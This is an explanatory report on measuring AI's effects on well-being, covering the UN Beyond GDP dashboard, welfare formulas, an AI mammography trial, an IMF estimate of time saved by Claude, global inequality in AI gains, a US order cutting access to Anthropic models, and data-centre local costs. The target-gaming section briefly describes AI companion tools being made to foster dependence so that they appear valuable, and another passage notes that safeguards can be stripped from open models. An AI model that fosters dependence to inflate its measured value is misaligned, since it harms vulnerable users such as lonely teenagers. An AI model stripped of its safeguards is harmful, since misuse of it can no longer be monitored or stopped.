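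Nobody has conclusively separated the two explanations, and both may be partly right. AI makes the question more pressing because it could change what people regard as the best possible life. If AI led to cures for most cancers, people might raise their standards and keep answering 6. National surveys could prepare for this cheaply by also asking people to rate their lives as they were five years ago.

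### The UN expert group's dashboard

A dashboard shows several measures side by side. The largest recent proposal is *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig led. UN member states had asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP, and the group published 31 in May 2026.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
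|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, violence against women by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness, homicides |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Income inequality, wealth of the richest 1%, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, young people out of work and education, natural assets |

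Nearly half the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect them. The group wants governments to start national versions by 2027 and use them in budgets. It also wants the UN to publish an annual progress report on every country from 2027.

AI was one of the group's reasons for looking beyond GDP. The group described a future in which much faster productivity growth, mass unemployment and new weapons could all happen together. At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that people shouldn't judge AI by its effect on GDP alone, the United Nations reported.

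Several indicators could pick up harm from AI, including those for loneliness and for people who want more work than they have. The indicator most directly linked to AI is the share of people with computer skills, though the group concedes that it doesn't fully capture who gets the opportunities and who faces the risks. None of the 31 indicators tracks the probability of a catastrophe. A country could improve on all of them while its AI companies took increasing risks, so a shared objective would need a separate measure of catastrophic risk.

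The dashboard also mostly leaves out spillovers, the effects of one country's actions on people in others. The group says comprehensive indicators of these are "currently lacking", and the best existing index mainly covers rich countries. The group wants somebody, perhaps the World Bank, to develop a method for tracking spillovers from 2027, and its examples of what to measure include cyberactivity and open-source software. AI will make these hard to score, because a company that releases a model for anyone to download gives clinics and schools abroad a free tool but may also give one to criminals. Until such indicators exist, a country could score well on the dashboard even if much of the harm from its AI industry occurred abroad.

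### Why the experts couldn't agree on one number

If AI raises both incomes and loneliness, a dashboard of separate indicators doesn't show whether people are better off overall. The expert group therefore wanted a few headline numbers, but its members couldn't agree on any and published two illustrations instead.

One starts from average household income and adjusts it for inequality, relative to the world median in a fixed year. The group left open which measure of inequality to use. A simple version could use the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it:

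adjusted income = average income × (1 − Gini) ÷ (1 − reference Gini)

Suppose the reference Gini is 0.36, and a country has an average income of $22,000 and a Gini of 0.44. Its adjusted income is $22,000 × 0.56 ÷ 0.64, or $19,250. If AI then raises average income by 5% but also raises the Gini to 0.48, adjusted income falls by 2.5%, to about $18,770.

The other illustration makes further deductions for poor health, pollution and other shortfalls. If people would give up about 3% of their income for another year of healthy life, a country five years short of the benchmark would lose about 14% of its score. Researchers have such estimates for life expectancy, but not yet for some of the other things the group wants to include.

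The disagreement is partly about how much priority the worse off should get. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, gives a version of the priority rule in which a number ρ (rho) sets this:

W = (average of u^(1−ρ))^(1 ÷ (1−ρ))

Suppose a society has two people, with incomes of $10,000 and $40,000, and u is income. AI cuts the poorer person's income to $8,000 and raises the richer person's to $50,000.

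| ρ | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | $29,000 | +16% |
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 | None |
| 2 | $16,000 | $13,793 | −14% |

(When ρ is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two incomes.) Three honest statisticians using the same data could therefore report that AI had helped, made no difference or done harm.

Fleurbaey, who advised the expert group, argues that officials can't avoid this choice by publishing only a dashboard. Anyone who makes consistent decisions from one is ranking its dimensions, even if they never write it down. But no single number will satisfy everyone, so he would publish one for each main view of a good society, alongside a dashboard that explains why each number changes. One would be a libertarian measure that compares what people keep after tax with what they earned in the market.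 A tax on AI profits that paid for benefits would raise the egalitarian number and could lower the libertarian one, and voters could see both effects.

Others worry that a set of several numbers will not replace GDP, because GDP is a single number. *‘Beyond GDP’ Requires Replacement, Not Just Additional Metrics* (2026) argues for a single better number to replace it, and Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Progressing Beyond GDP towards a Multidimensional Living Standards Index*. A single number may get more publicity. For checking whether a government kept its word, though, it matters more that the government chose its number in advance than that every country chose the same one.

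### Telling AI's effect from everything else

Even if researchers could measure well-being perfectly, they would need to know what would have happened without AI to work out how much of a change AI had caused.

Researchers in Sweden could measure the effect of one use of AI, in breast-cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups too large to be luck must have come from the AI-supported method.

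Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, according to a summary by epocrates, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes.

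The trial also shows how much data it takes to detect an effect. Its main test was whether AI led to more *interval cancers*, which doctors find between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, and weaker evidence that it was better. The trial doesn't yet show how many lives AI saved, because finding a tumour earlier helps only if treatment then goes better.

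Nobody can run the same experiment on a country. People and companies that choose to use AI differ from those that don't. Wars, elections and interest rates also affect well-being, and trends in well-being already differed between countries before AI arrived. Grafton, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Is global human well-being peaking?*, used data since 1990 to project that income and life expectancy, taken together, will have peaked before 2050 for about two-thirds of the world's people. If well-being falls after a country with a projected peak adopts AI, it may have fallen anyway.

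The effect may also be too small for surveys to detect. Suppose AI raises a country's average life satisfaction by 0.02 points in a year. If answers typically vary by about two points from person to person, a survey would need around 157,000 people each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. International surveys often interview about 1,000 people per country.

Economists have trouble even with productivity, which statistical offices measure far more often. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no sign of AI in the American totals, then changed that assessment in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Brynjolfsson also sees an AI effect, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes his concession that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend. (He also co-founded a company that helps businesses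 adopt AI.)

A more promising approach is to measure AI's effect one use at a time. A city that plans to put an AI tutor in all its schools could choose at random which schools get it first, then compare pupils after a year. Countries could add up the results of many such trials, but the total would miss effects on people outside each trial. If an AI tool helps job applicants write better letters, applicants who have it will get more interviews, but perhaps only by taking them from those who don't. A trial would show a gain, but giving the tool to everyone in a country might produce none. Randomising whole towns instead of individuals would catch some of these effects.

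### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Officials who are judged on a number tend to aim for it, and they are already judged on GDP. According to the International Environment Forum, Basu told reporters that countries are so focused on beating each other on GDP that they neglect ordinary people's well-being. A new target could cause much the same problem.

Consumer surplus would be an especially risky target for AI companies. Surveys measure it by how much people would want to be paid to give up a tool, and a company can raise that amount by making the tool more useful or by making people dependent on it. If a lonely teenager can't bear a month without a chatbot companion, that dependence would count as a large gain in welfare.

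Hospitals could game a target for the number of cancers they detect by setting the AI to flag every faint shadow. More women would have biopsies and treatment for tumours that might never have harmed them. The Swedish researchers guarded against this by also counting false alarms and interval cancers, which are hard to reduce together by changing a single setting. A government could pair its measures in the same way, for example by tracking loneliness alongside the use of AI companions.

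The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants national statistical offices to compile the dashboards, but asks universities and civil society to run their own analyses where governments may have a conflict of interest, such as on human rights and inequality. A newer weakness of independent surveys is that people can get a chatbot to fill them in. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to detect bots. They also listed an invented AI tool among the answers to catch inattentive respondents, and nobody chose it.

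### Missing data in poor countries

The expert group's annex shows that many countries lack data for the group's dashboard. Only 18% of countries have data on whether people were satisfied with their last experience of a public service, and 26% on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark. About half have data on computer skills. Among countries in conflict, 33% have data on conflict deaths. The gaps are worst in the least developed countries, where statistical offices have the least money.

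Much of the existing data is too old to show the effects of recent AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but in early 2026 the latest international figures were from 2021 for healthy life expectancy, 2020 for low-birthweight babies and 2019 for air pollution in cities. Life satisfaction is an exception, since the polling company Gallup asks about it every year in more than 140 countries. The group would still like governments to run their own surveys so that they depend less on a private company.

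If a statistical office filled the gaps by asking a language model to answer as a farmer in Chad or a nurse in Laos, it would undercount the people whose lives were going worst. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared models' answers with the life-satisfaction answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The models largely reproduced how well-being varied with social and economic position, but their answers were much less spread out than the real ones. Satellite images and mobile-phone records, which the expert group also suggests, at least come from the places in question, but researchers would still need to survey some people there to learn what the patterns mean for their lives.

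## Where have AI's economic gains and losses fallen so far?

Official statistics in many countries are too old to show what AI has done there, but chatbot companies can see where people use their chatbots and for what. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, uses one company's records to estimate how much working time AI saves, and for whom.

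### How much working time AI saves

Anthropic publishes data on what people do with its chatbot, Claude. The study uses five releases of this data between January 2025 and February 2026, each covering about a million conversations. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task, such as modifying software or writing a press release, from an American catalogue of jobs. The last three releases also break the conversations down by country.

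Fan and Nguyen turned these records into a *labour cost equivalent*, which is what it would cost to pay people for the hours that AI saves:

labour cost equivalent = conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

They give the example of modifying existing software:

1. This task made up 4.3% of conversations in February 2026. If people have 800 million AI conversations a week across all companies' tools, that is about 34 million.
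2. The task takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, so each conversation saves 3.24 hours.
3. At an American computing wage of $50.89 an hour, the saving is $5.64 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

The full estimate repeats this for every task, using each country's own wages. It comes to $2.7 trillion a year for 86 countries, or 3.4% of their combined GDP.

The weakest number is the 800 million. Outside estimates suggest that 18.9 million people use Claude's website each month. Fan and Nguyen assumed that half of them are active on any given day and have three conversations each, which makes about 200 million a week, and that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use. Other assumptions give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. (That range belongs with a middle estimate of $2.9 trillion in the paper's appendix. Scaled to the headline figure, it would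 be about $1.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion.)

The true figure could be lower still. Fan and Nguyen assumed that 50% of monthly users are active on a given day, the top of the 30% to 50% range in industry benchmarks. Using 30%, along with the market share from their most cautious case, would lower the total to little more than $1 trillion.

The estimate more than doubled from its August 2025 level of $1.2 trillion, mostly because the number of conversations grew. But Fan and Nguyen inferred that growth from visits to Claude's website and assumed Claude's market share stayed the same. If some of the new visitors had switched from ChatGPT, the estimate would count them as new AI use.

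The hours saved are Claude's own guesses. Within their margins of error, the total ranges only from $2.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion, but those margins wouldn't show whether Claude consistently overestimates how much time it saves.

High-income countries account for 96% of the total savings. This is partly because their wages are higher, so an hour saved in Zurich counts for more than an hour saved in Dhaka. Measuring the savings as a share of GDP removes much of that effect, but they still amount to 4.2% in high-income countries, about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. High-income countries would therefore be far ahead even under the logarithmic welfare function, which counts only percentage gains.

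### What happens to the saved hours

Saving time doesn't necessarily improve well-being, because a saved hour might mean getting home earlier, doing more work for the same pay, or losing a job. Fan and Nguyen don't estimate how the gain is split between workers and employers, and they leave out lost jobs and the cost of the AI itself. Their method also doesn't involve asking users what the tools are worth to them, as the consumer-surplus surveys did.

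In education, the estimated value of time saved can differ greatly from the actual benefit to students. The study counts each conversation that helps a student with coursework as saving about two and a half hours of work, valued at an education worker's wage. The United Nations panel describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Türkiye, in which an ordinary chatbot improved their results in maths practice by 48% but they did worse when tested later. A version that gave hints improved practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm. Both chatbots might save time, but the labour cost equivalent counts skipped work as a gain even when the student loses the learning that the work would have provided.

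### How the gains divide within a country

Fan and Nguyen also built an index of whether the saved hours go mainly to better-paid or worse-paid occupations. They sort workers into nine broad groups and rank the groups by pay:

index = (2 ÷ μ) × Σ g × e × (R − ½), where μ = Σ g × e

Here g is a group's share of the hours saved, e is its share of workers, and R is its position on the pay ladder, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The index can run from −1 to 1. It is zero if the hours saved are in proportion to employment, and positive if they go mainly to better-paid groups. The United States scores 0.49, based on these figures:

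| American occupations, from lowest to highest paid | Share of workers | Share of hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups, from elementary jobs to craft and trade | 47.7% | 10.7% |
| Technicians | 17.4% | 0% |
| Professionals | 23.2% | 83.6% |
| Managers | 11.7% | 5.7% |

(Technicians score zero because the American job catalogue puts them in with professionals.)

Tanzania scores 0.98. Almost all the hours saved there are in professional jobs, which employ fewer than 5% of workers. When every saved hour falls in one group, the formula reduces to 2R − 1, where R is the group's pay rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.98 puts that group at about the 99th percentile of pay.

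American professionals are at about the 77th percentile, because there are many of them and managers earn more than they do. Even if they had received every hour saved in the United States, the country would have scored only 0.53. About nine-tenths of the difference between the two countries therefore comes from how many professionals each has and where they rank, and very little comes from AI spreading further into other American jobs. A Tanzanian farmer is still much less likely than an American worker to have a job that AI currently helps with, but training more professionals might narrow that gap as much as improving chatbots would.

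(The formula also gives extra weight to groups with more workers. The standard version of the index, which matches the curves in the paper, gives the United States 0.44.)

Scores near 1 may partly result from how Anthropic protects privacy. Anthropic withholds tasks that come up only a few times in a country, so only the most common tasks remain visible where few people use Claude. In 20 of the 81 countries with full data for all three periods, every visible conversation fell into a single occupation group.

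Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index fell in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. People were using Claude less for software and more for education, sales and office work. The index fell faster where English is an official language, perhaps because models were trained on more of those countries' laws, textbooks and business documents. But the difference was only about 0.005 points per three months, far smaller than the gap between Tanzania and the United States. Some of the fall may also come from a wider range of people using Claude, rather than a change in how people use AI generally.

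All of this comes from one provider's website, so it excludes other chatbots, companies that connect their own software to Claude, and China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. It also excludes people elsewhere who use free Chinese models, which could matter most in poor countries.

### Who owns the computing power and who uses AI

Ownership is even more concentrated than use. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and all others produced 13. Private companies developed 91% of notable models. At several steps in making AI chips, one company has at least 80% of the world market. Examples include Nvidia in chip design and the Dutch company ASML in the machines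 that print the most advanced chips.

This affects who gains because the owners can charge everyone else. If a Kenyan bank uses AI to replace some of its clerks, part of what it saves goes to a foreign AI company, and Kenya loses the income tax on the clerks' wages. Workers in poorer countries also help build AI, but for little pay. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that some Kenyan workers who labelled data to train leading models earned $1.32 to $2 an hour in 2023, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

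More than half of the people using ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 lived in developing countries. But those countries have 6.8 billion people, and a much smaller share of them use AI than in high-income countries. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones. Those percentages exclude people who aren't online.

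### What poorer countries need in order to benefit

The World Bank advises most developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, and build the most advanced models later, if ever. The five largest American builders of AI data centres expect to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly GDP.

Even adopting a chatbot requires basics that many places lack. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet access. In the same region, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text, so a free text-based AI tutor is of little use to most of them.

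Tools that work in rich countries can also fail elsewhere. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in high-income countries. A tool that checked photographs for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than 20% of nurses' images because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training data. Fixing such problems takes local data, people who understand both the software and the clinic, and some computing power.

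Simple AI tools can bring large benefits when they fit local conditions. In Ghana, a maths tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped farmers adjust to the coming season, and some had net savings of up to $560. But in Kenya, an AI business adviser on WhatsApp helped only the small businesses that were already doing well, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow.

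Governments also need to know which tools work before they buy them. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Rwanda is the only one of 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy, though this is weak evidence that a country is ready for AI.

### Will AI widen the gap between countries?

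The argument that AI will benefit rich countries more is that they already have the electricity, skills and data that poorer countries lack, and more of their jobs involve work that AI does well. In the most optimistic scenario the World Bank cites, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing countries.

Developing countries would still grow faster than rich ones, so they would keep catching up, but much more slowly than without AI. At those rates, the ratio of rich countries' output to poor countries' output would halve in about 56 years, instead of about 25 without AI. Poorer countries would be better off than without AI, but further behind rich countries. This is a clear improvement if we simply add up everyone's gains, but people who object to inequality between countries for its own sake would also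 see a loss.

The opposing argument is that AI is unusually cheap to copy. A developer in Dakar can download an open model, whose maker has published its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), and adapt it to Wolof without paying for the research behind it. AI is also spreading faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and electricity 40, but middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. And expertise is scarcest in poor countries, so a tool that is worse than a specialist doctor could do the most good where there is no specialist.

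Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, though. ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, yet very few internet users in low-income countries had adopted it. Cheaper models alone would do little for people without electricity or a tool in their own language.

The outlook is better for middle-income countries. In a survey of registered businesses in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of small firms used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. Most workers in poorer countries are in even smaller businesses, which the survey left out. About two-thirds of the projected productivity gap between advanced and developing economies comes from differences in AI adoption, which governments can change. So AI could help middle-income countries such as India and Mexico catch up with advanced economies, while the poorest countries fall further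 behind both.

The supply of open models could also shrink. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. A country that plans to build on open models relies on companies in the United States, China and Europe to keep giving them away.

### Jobs and young workers

Poorer countries have less to lose from automation in the short run. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%.

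The jobs at risk from AI include many of the better office jobs in poorer countries, such as those in call centres. One large online freelancing platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. Other research has found no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggested that AI could increase it by making outsourced workers more productive. In China and India, online job advertisements fell after generative AI arrived, and they fell most for entry-level jobs.

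The evidence on young workers in rich countries is also mixed. In August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The United Nations panel cites an earlier American estimate of about 15%, as well as Danish data that showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

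*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but there was no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring (reported by Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

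These results can be reconciled. A company that is unsure how many people it will need can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone, so hiring of young people would fall first and total employment would barely move. The Canadian result is a reason for caution about attributing the fall to AI, because a weak economy also hurts people starting out in any occupation. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs removes some of that effect, but not the effect of a slump that mainly hits software companies. The UN panel adds that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

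If AI is leading companies to hire fewer junior programmers, the harm could outlast the lost wages, because people learn much of their trade in a first job. The labour cost equivalent would still show a gain, because it includes the hours companies save by not hiring but leaves out the lost jobs.

### How a foreign government can cut off access

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

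Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) said it did so to ensure compliance, and that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The government had not published the text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, so the wording comes from Anthropic's account. Amazon's cloud business, which also sold access to the models, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

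The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally serve to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country. It can write to a company to say that a particular product now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to a foreign person working for Anthropic. A company that can't check every user's nationality has little choice but to shut the service down.

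Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use these laws against people who only type questions into a model, and said it raised legal questions. Rozenshtein thought the government's claim to this authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. By the end of June the government had authorised release to specific trusted partners, and Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

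The order cited national security, and a power like this can protect foreigners too. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, people everywhere would benefit from a government that could switch it off within hours. But people outside the United States had no vote on the decision and no warning. Riso (2026) concluded in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that Europe could lose access to advanced AI "at a stroke".

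Open models offer some protection, because their makers can't take back a copy that somebody has downloaded. However, the United Nations panel notes that makers also can't monitor or stop misuse of those copies, and people can strip out the safeguards. Open models may also be less capable than the best closed ones.

A country can use the best foreign AI model and keep an open one as a backup. In an invented example, a hospital correctly handles 1,000 cases a month with the foreign model, 950 with the open model and 800 with no AI. If the foreign model is unavailable for one month of the year, the hospital correctly handles 11,800 cases that year using the foreign model alone, 11,400 using only the open model, and 11,950 using the foreign model with the open one as a backup. The backup is worth having if handling 150 more cases correctly than with the foreign model alone justifies the cost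 of the staff and computers to run it.

Those computers also create dependence. A local data centre protects a country from losing a cloud service, but the World Bank points out that the centre still needs chips from a few foreign suppliers. The Bank suggests that countries combine open models with shared regional computing centres, which would cost each country less than building its own.

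## What do places that host data centres gain and lose?

A country that wants its own computing power needs sites for data centres. The people living nearby bear most of the nuisance, as in the English village of Iver, while the people who use the AI can live anywhere. The best measurements of these local gains and losses come from the United States, especially Virginia, its leading state for data centres.

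### Taxes and tax breaks

Property tax is the clearest local gain. A 2024 review by the Virginia legislature's research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found that data centres supplied from under 1% to 31% of local revenue in established markets, News-Press NOW reported. A briefing sheet on the Minnesota House of Representatives website says data centres paid Virginia's Loudoun County $733 million in property tax in 2024, a third of its total.

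Virginia gives up state revenue to attract data centres. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* puts the cost of the state's sales-tax exemption at $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. According to George Mason University (2026), JLARC found that about 48 cents of every dollar exempted comes back as other revenue. At that rate, the exemption's net cost was about $830 million. Taxpayers across Virginia pay for the exemption, although Loudoun collects the property tax on the data centres it hosts.

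The largest companies might have come without it. Brookings found that incentives amount to about 2% of construction investment in counties with "hyperscale" centres, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own use. Those companies choose sites mainly for power, land and fibre-optic cables. For centres that rent out space, incentives are 62% of investment, so they probably matter more, but these centres also bring fewer jobs. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings.)

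### Jobs, wages and house prices

JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, attributes 74,000 jobs in the state to data centres. George Mason University notes that about 59,000 of these are temporary construction jobs, and that each site has about 50 permanent jobs, half of them contract positions.

Job totals also depend on *multipliers*. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the standard models add jobs at suppliers and in the shops where workers spend their wages. If each permanent job is counted as supporting two others, 50 jobs become 150. These are gross figures, so they include people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

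Brookings researchers Dany Bahar and Greg Wright tried to remove that problem by comparing places that got a data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. They found roughly 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county, no change in wages, and house prices 2% to 5% higher.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects between 1995 and 2020. When a county's data-centre revenue grew about 2.7-fold, total employment rose by 3.9%, although this result was not statistically significant in comparisons between counties in the same state. Total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9%. This suggests that more people were earning but average pay changed little, which fits the Brookings result on pay.

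They also found that house prices rose by about 18%, which helps owners and hurts renters. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Helen Liu, 2026), a Princeton thesis, found no average effect on prices in Virginia and Texas. But it compared homes within 1.5 miles of a data centre with homes 5 to 10 miles away, so it would miss a county-wide rise.

### Electricity bills

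Until recently, data centres don't seem to have raised household electricity bills, although residents often fear that they will. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that between 2015 and 2024, doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%. Power grids have large fixed costs, and a big new customer that pays part of them leaves less for everyone else to pay.

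Data centres may also choose states where power is getting cheaper, which would make them look good for prices. To get around this, the researchers used the length of highway that federal planners drew in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centres follow the cables. The plausible range for the effect runs from 1.4% to 12.1%. But it is half as large for 2019 to 2024, and simpler comparisons within states show almost nothing. There is therefore better evidence that data centres didn't raise bills than that they cut them. (Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies largely fund.)

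Alvarez and colleagues found slightly higher prices in counties with more data centres, but the difference also disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. In a revised version, they report price increases that emerge later.

The effect on electricity costs could easily be worse in future than it has been so far. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result, because new supply may now cost more than old supply. In the PJM grid region, which covers 13 states, Brookings reports that the cost of power supply rose almost sevenfold within a year, to $14.7 billion, and attributes nearly two-thirds of the increase to data centres. Their share is about $8 billion, or $125 for each of the 65 million people the grid serves.

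*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if by 2030 developers built all 371 data centres announced in Texas. In one representative case, households paid 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 more a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Developers won't build every project they announce, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

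### Water, noise and air

JLARC judged the industry's water use in Virginia sustainable for now. It also found that backup diesel generators did little harm, emitting only 7% of what their permits allowed in 2023, according to Henrico Citizen's *Development of data centers could triple energy demands if unconstrained*. WVTF's *Data center report shows high cost of Virginia's high tech future* (2024) reported that environmental groups said the agency had failed to assess these effects properly. The revised study by Alvarez and colleagues gives some support to concerns about water, since it found that withdrawals for public supply rose in counties with more data centres. JLARC said noise can be difficult to fix once a data centre stands near homes.

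Most of the air pollution from data centres comes from the power plants that supply them, which are often far away. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimated that American data centres cause $25 billion of damage a year, including climate damage, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. A larger share of the pollution is local when a company builds its own power plant on site.

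### The Colossus data centres in Memphis

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), trains its chatbot Grok at the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. Scientific American reported that the turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and send their power to Tennessee.

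xAI paid Shelby County, which includes Memphis, $12.5 million in property tax for 2025. According to the Daily Memphian's *Tax revenue from xAI projected to double*, the county expects almost $28 million once xAI's second Memphis data centre is on the tax rolls. The job figures come from people promoting the data centres. NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk’s xAI Economic Growth Claims* cites a claim of up to 500 high-paying jobs, and the Mississippi Governor's Office promised "hundreds of permanent jobs" from another xAI data centre in Southaven.

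In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used measurements from space to track nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust gas that harms people's lungs. From April to July 2026, the increase within 5 km of the turbines was about 49% of the average level there in the previous two years. It was the most unusual increase among 656 American urban locations. About 116,000 people live in the worst-affected area. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, three-quarters are Black and 27% live in poverty. The nearest recently active official monitor for this gas is 25 km away.

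The exhaust also forms fine particles that travel much further. Qiang and colleagues estimate that these particles cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a cost of $49 million at the value of a statistical life they used. The table breaks down that total by state.

| Place | Main gains | Deaths per year | Value of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Almost $28m a year in county tax (projected), plus city tax and jobs | 1.5 | $17m |
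| Mississippi, which authorised the turbines | Tax revenue and hundreds of jobs (promised) | 0.8 | $9m |
| Other states | No tax revenue | 2.0 | $23m |

(The Tennessee tax figure covers both Memphis data centres.)

Tennessee's tax revenue is larger than the monetary value assigned to the deaths in the state, so an official who compared only those two numbers could approve the project. Nearly half of the deaths occur in other states, which get none of the tax. The estimate leaves out childhood asthma and ozone, and using a more recent study of how particles affect adults would nearly double the estimated deaths.

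Nearly all of this harm comes from turbines without *selective catalytic reduction* (SCR), equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Adding SCR to those turbines would prevent about 88% of the deaths. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, the health benefits of SCR are 1.49 to 1.62 times its cost when everyone affected is counted. If Mississippi counts only its own residents, the ratio falls below 0.3. Regulators treated the turbines as temporary, and over a one-year stay the benefits are only 0.18 times the cost, even counting everyone. A turbine could therefore move from site to site for decades without any regulator finding SCR worthwhile.

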